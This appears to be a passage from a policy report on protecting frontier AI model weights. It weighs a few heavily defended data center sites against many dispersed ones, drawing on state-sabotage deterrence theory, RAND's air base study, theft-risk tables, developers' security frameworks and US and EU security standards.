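The earlier formula for shared flaws also applies to the destruction or failure of sites. If each site has a 2% chance of failing in a year, and three-quarters of that risk comes from causes that hit every site, the chance of losing all sites is 2% with one site and about 1.5% with two or more.

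### Sabotage as a state's aim

A state may want to destroy a rival's AI project even if it has no use for the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. It calls the theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper argues that no major power can accept a rival gaining decisive superiority through AI, so each will sabotage any project that seems close to achieving it. Sabotage could begin with spies quietly spoiling a training run, continue with cyberattacks on power plants or data centers, and end with missiles. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

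Consolidation would make such threats easier to carry out, because a rival can see a gigawatt campus from space and would have only three to target. According to the theory, this vulnerability could even keep the peace, since a state that hid or hardened its data centers might seem to be preparing to win the race. A developer, however, wants its own campuses to survive.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side promised to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence about how close a rival was to a breakthrough. Other critics point out that a strike on a nuclear power's territory could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, and might only delay the project.

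The length of the delay would depend on what the attacker destroys. A developer with offline backups and three other campuses loses a quarter of its capacity and perhaps a week of training. One that trains at a single campus still has the model but has nowhere to continue training it. Nobody has tested the theory, and the strikes on Amazon are only a partial precedent, because Iran said it attacked the company for supporting the US military, not to stop an AI project.

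### RAND's air base study

In the early 1950s, RAND studied a similar problem for the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues published the results in 1954 as *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*. The Air Force planned to send its medium-range bombers to overseas bases in wartime. These bases were close to Soviet targets, which reduced the need for fuel and refueling aircraft, but they were also close to Soviet bombers. Because many aircraft, fuel stocks and repair shops would be concentrated at a few bases, a surprise attack could have destroyed much of the force on the ground.

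The analysts compared four ways of basing the bombers on cost and on how much of the force could still reach its targets after a Soviet attack. Bombers that flew the whole way from the United States would be safer but need a costly fleet of refueling aircraft. RAND favored keeping the bombers at home and using overseas bases only for short refueling stops. An attack on one of those bases would destroy some fuel and a runway, but few aircraft.

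RAND's solution relied on keeping the expensive assets away from the exposed locations, and that separation matters as much as the number of locations. An AI developer can do something similar by keeping its strongest model and most of its chips inland, with only relays and smaller models near foreign customers. The study also measured a force by how much of it would survive an attack, rather than by its size beforehand. By that standard, one two-gigawatt campus is worse than two one-gigawatt campuses, unless it is much better defended.

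The comparison has a limit, because bombers can take off when a warning arrives. A campus has to withstand the attack where it stands.

### Are a few sites easier to defend?

Supporters of consolidation reply that a developer or government can afford to defend a few sites properly, with measures that would be implausible for thirty. For example, Reuters reports that the UAE is considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling for its AI campus. It may also put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains.

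An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a government has six air defense batteries, each battery independently stops 90% of incoming drones, and one hit disables a site. Three sites would get two batteries each and let 1% of drones through, while six sites would get one each and let 10% through. If an attacker spreads 20 drones evenly across the sites, the average loss is about 6.5% of total capacity with three sites and 30% with six.

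But the result reverses if the attacker has a missile that the batteries cannot stop. One such missile destroys a third of the capacity when there are three sites and a sixth when there are six. An attacker with many such missiles can destroy all the sites in either case. Better defense is therefore a much stronger reason to consolidate against criminals, activists and limited drone attacks than against a major power at war. The UAE is considering both heavier defenses and dispersal. Unlike dispersal, building underground also helps against theft, because earth absorbs radio signals as well as blasts.

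### How many sites are enough?

The first few sites account for most of the savings in spare capacity. Going from n sites to n + 1 cuts the spare capacity a developer needs from 1/(n − 1) of its normal capacity to 1/n, a reduction of 1/(n(n − 1)). The third site saves 1/2 of normal capacity, the fourth 1/6, the fifth 1/12 and the tenth 1/72.

The table compares this with the risk of theft, using the earlier assumption that one site has a 2% chance per year of having a copy stolen. The cost is for a developer that needs one gigawatt, at Gerber's price for an ordinary campus.

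| Sites | Spare capacity | Cost of spare capacity | Yearly chance of theft, all risk local | Yearly chance of theft, three-quarters shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | $59 billion | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 50% | $30 billion | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 33% | $20 billion | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 25% | $15 billion | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 11% | $6.6 billion | 18.3% | 6.4% |
| 30 | 3.4% | $2.0 billion | 45.5% | 15.4% |

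Going from two sites to four saves $39 billion. Going from four to ten saves another $13 billion but roughly doubles the chance of theft. Each site also needs its own guards, fences and accreditation, and the cost column does not include these. Three to five sites therefore provide most of the benefit, though the best number depends on risks that nobody has measured. A developer that needs ten gigawatts may not have this choice, because no campus yet comes close to supplying a third of that.

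The location of these sites matters as much as their number. Amazon's zones in the Gulf were close enough together for a single campaign to reach several of them, and the data centers in Virginia shared a grid. Four sites on separate grids and out of range of likely attackers could be more resilient than ten in one region. Using different power and cooling equipment at each site would further reduce the faults they have in common. This would help a thief less than using different computers to hold the weights, as long as the power and cooling controls have no path to those computers.

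A developer can also prepare more sites than it uses to store the weights. Suppose it keeps its strongest model at three campuses and builds a fourth to the same standard, but only for less sensitive work. A thief who breaks into the fourth finds no copy of the strongest model. If one of the three burns, a courier can bring an encrypted drive to the fourth within a day or so. The developer would still have to guard the fourth site as strictly as the others from the start, since a spy could plant a device there and wait for the weights to arrive.

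## What have developers and governments committed to?

In their main safety frameworks, none of the leading developers promises to meet SL5 or limits how many sites may hold a model's weights. The US government wants data centers that can resist the most capable states, but its standards for them are unfinished, and the available drafts are voluntary. Meanwhile, developers and government agencies are both adding sites.

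### Anthropic's security policy

Anthropic uses its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), rather than RAND's. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists protecting weights from theft as one of the standard's two aims. The company narrowed the standard that same month. Anthropic (2026) explains on the policy's web page that the earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excludes all sophisticated insiders and everyone working inside the company for a state. The standard therefore does not cover theft by an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, even if that employee is unsophisticated.

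Since version 3.0, a full rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. In version 3.4, effective July 8, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic won't commit to SL4 on its own, because if careful developers paused to improve their security, less careful ones might set the pace of AI development.

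Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic also decides what counts as a good argument, and so has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

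SL4 may also be too low for Anthropic's aim, which is that even attackers backed by top states should gain little from stealing the weights of models that automate research. RAND designed SL4 to stop a state's routine operations, but stealing a model that could do the work of a whole research staff would probably be one of that state's top priorities. The required level could change, because the policy only requires security against the strongest attackers outside a credible international safety regime. If such a regime included every major AI power, developers could protect their weights against fewer states and would have less reason to consolidate into a few sites, but they would have to trust the member states not to steal the weights.

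### Which controls Anthropic uses

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), ASL-3 does not cover states that use chains of zero-days. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

The summary lists ten controls. Several match measures that RAND and the draft SL5 standard recommend: limits on outbound bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on cloud storage locations, and a ban on unapproved software. Administrators with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the controls, so outsiders cannot tell how low the bandwidth limit is or how many storage locations Anthropic permits. Restricting storage locations is a step toward consolidation, but the restriction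 could allow three locations or fifty.

rud.is also reports why Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. New computing capacity comes from several providers, and some have weaker security than others. As developers get better at blocking distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The first of these problems is an argument for consolidation from a company that is itself expanding across providers.

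### Anthropic's test of an isolated network

Anthropic has also tried working under much stricter rules. *Previous goals* (2026) describes the candidate projects the company considered in February 2026. They included a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs, and a system in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through an interface without access to the raw weights. By April, Anthropic had chosen the secure environment and a way to prove which set of weights produced an answer.

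In May, the company postponed the deadline for the first phase of the secure environment from May 15 to September 30 to free staff for more ordinary security work. Early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October 19 Anthropic was more optimistic. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports that it has built prototype environments, run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun to introduce some of the necessary controls in its real systems. It plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". That fits RAND's finding that developers can already build highly secure facilities for serving a trained model. Anthropic has not published the productivity results. It also did not build matching physical security for the prototype, so the test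 can show how isolation affects researchers but not whether a spy could get into the building.

In the second project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This gives some protection against sabotage because it would reveal whether someone had swapped in an altered model, but it would not by itself stop anyone from copying the original.

Under the roadmap, Anthropic's most valuable model could also arrive before the company's main security goal is due. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The security goal, to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements, has a target date of July 1, 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive, but it describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

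### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Its 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could help people cause mass casualties, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic arrived at the same level for automated research, and both companies presented it as a level the whole industry should meet. Nevo criticizes the choice of SL2 for mass-casualty risks because SL2 isn't meant to stop organized criminals or insiders.

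OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify a RAND security level. Nevo objects that it did not commit the company to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. OpenAI did say in the framework that it would stop developing a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had defined adequate safeguards.

That rule became relevant in August 2026, when, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. A requirement like this can reduce the number of places where a model runs, because teams and machines that don't meet it lose access. That month, Anthropic said it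 had no plans to release a stronger internal model. Not releasing the model would make it easier to keep at a few sites.

Meta and xAI promised less in 2025. Meta planned to let only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models, and to prevent theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claimed protection only against motivated non-state attackers.

### US standards for AI data centers

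The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It said centers running AI on the government's most sensitive data must resist attacks by the most capable states. The plan gives instructions to federal agencies and does not bind developers.

Compliance with NIST's draft SP 800-239, the analysis by Guo and Tomlinson, is voluntary. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, agencies may later write it into contracts, as they did with NIST's general catalog of security controls. The draft divides responsibility among the data center's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but puts most of the emphasis on the operator. If contracts require compliance, a developer may have to leave rented sites whose landlords cannot comply.

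The draft does not cover buildings, perimeters or staff, which matter most for consolidation. NIST (2026) discussed them at a workshop on July 22 and 23, with speakers or session chairs from the intelligence, defense and energy agencies. Tomlinson, who works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presented a framework for an AI data center security standard. RAND presented its SL3 standard. The SL5 Task Force presented its draft and AI705, an adaptation of the SCIF rules for AI data centers.

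The agenda shows which options officials heard about, but not which they prefer. The choice would matter because RAND's SL3 controls would probably let most sites stay open, while the SL5 draft would make each additional site expensive.

RAND and the SL5 Task Force both adapt existing government rules. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends this approach. It found that the most widely used security standards were not written for AI training, so developers and data center operators have to improvise controls. Without a common standard, customers and governments cannot consistently compare developers' promises.

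### Laws that bind developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how developers secure unreleased weights, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments but sets no minimum level of security, it gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separate from the documents it writes to comply with laws like this.

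Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. This makes stray copies easier to find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

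In the United States, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys. The requirements must cover risks such as theft, tampering and insiders, with special attention to the most capable systems. They can bind developers and hosting companies through defense contracts. Intelligence provisions passed with the act direct the NSA to prepare guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, but developers do not have to follow it.

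### Federal land and classified systems

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Three of these overlap with the five places where DOE had planned to concentrate its weapons-usable nuclear material, counting Oak Ridge because Y-12 is there. The guards who protect uranium at Y-12 do not automatically protect a private data center elsewhere on the Oak Ridge reservation. DOE wanted to find land and power quickly, so the program adds sites whether or not they are suitable for SL5.

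Government use of AI also spreads copies of model weights, because agencies that cannot share a network need separate copies. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on government AI capacity, adding almost 1.3 gigawatts across its top-secret, secret and unclassified cloud regions. But one machine can serve staff at several sites, as a Weight Enclave could. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers at three national laboratories share.

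Copies on classified systems may be harder to steal than those at commercial data centers, because classified systems already have vetted staff, guards and isolated networks. A developer that consolidates its own copies still has to include the copies on classified systems in its inventory, and it depends on the government to guard them.

### Public support for SL5

Nevo's proposal for reaching SL5, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, starts from the view that companies will not pay for enough security on their own. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer does not lose profits in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not.

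The proposal is meant to give the United States the option of SL5 before it needs it. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. Defense researchers would develop tools to rewrite insecure software and prove that critical programs work correctly. The government would share some of its technology for detecting tampering, which it has sometimes kept from companies. Nevo also suggests that employment law may need exceptions so that developers can screen staff more thoroughly, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. This could ease the SL5 Task Force's doubt about whether a private company can vet people well enough.

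Nevo wants full-scale SL5 facilities to follow the pilots. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as DOE does with its national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars, so the government could presumably afford only a few.

Nevo argues that developing these tools would not slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until they are needed. This argument is more convincing for software and chip security than for buildings. An SL5 campus kept empty would tie up scarce chips and power, and one already in use might not have room in an emergency. Government ownership would not guarantee good security, as the break-in at Y-12 showed.

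The table shows how each measure affects the number of sites and whether anyone has to follow it.

| Measure | Effect on the number of sites | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's controls | Slightly toward fewer, by restricting storage locations | Anthropic, which can change them |
| OpenAI's August 2026 restrictions on Astra | Possibly toward fewer | OpenAI, by its own decision |
| 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Neither | Each company, which can change its own |
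| California's SB 53 | Neither | The largest frontier developers |
| EU code of practice | Neither, but requires a register of locations | Companies that sign |
| AI Action Plan | Neither; asks for secure sites without giving a number | Federal agencies, as policy |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Neither | Nobody yet |
| 2026 defense act | Neither | The Pentagon, and suppliers through contracts |
| AI sites on federal land | More | Nobody has to build there |
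| Models on classified systems | More | The parties to each contract |
| Nevo's proposal | Fewer for the most valuable models | Nobody |

### Promises and construction

Developers are building much faster than they are making security commitments. OpenAI has contracted for 10 gigawatts in the United States. Anthropic is building its own data centers and renting machines on which it runs its own software without a cloud company's layer underneath. It added physical security and the security of these machines to its goals only in October 2026, because both matter more as construction grows.

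Some of the newest commitments concern the neighbors of data centers. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need and to publish construction plans before work begins, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). It also asked lawmakers to require some of these practices. The commitments Deutscher describes do not include protecting model weights.

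Publishing building plans could help a spy, but OpenAI kept an exception for "legitimate security information". The company could tell residents how large and noisy a building will be without revealing where its shielding, locks and cable routes are.

Local opposition could have a larger effect on the number of sites. Deutscher notes that OpenAI made its promises two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed limits on data center construction. Voters also approved dozens of ballot measures to restrict AI infrastructure. Such limits might lead developers to expand their existing campuses, which would favor consolidation. They might also lead developers to build many smaller sites or to build abroad.

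Developers are unlikely to wait for the standards before building. A campus begun in November 2026 could open around the end of 2027 if it were built as quickly as the fastest in Epoch AI's database. Its walls and floors may be finished before the government decides how to shield them.
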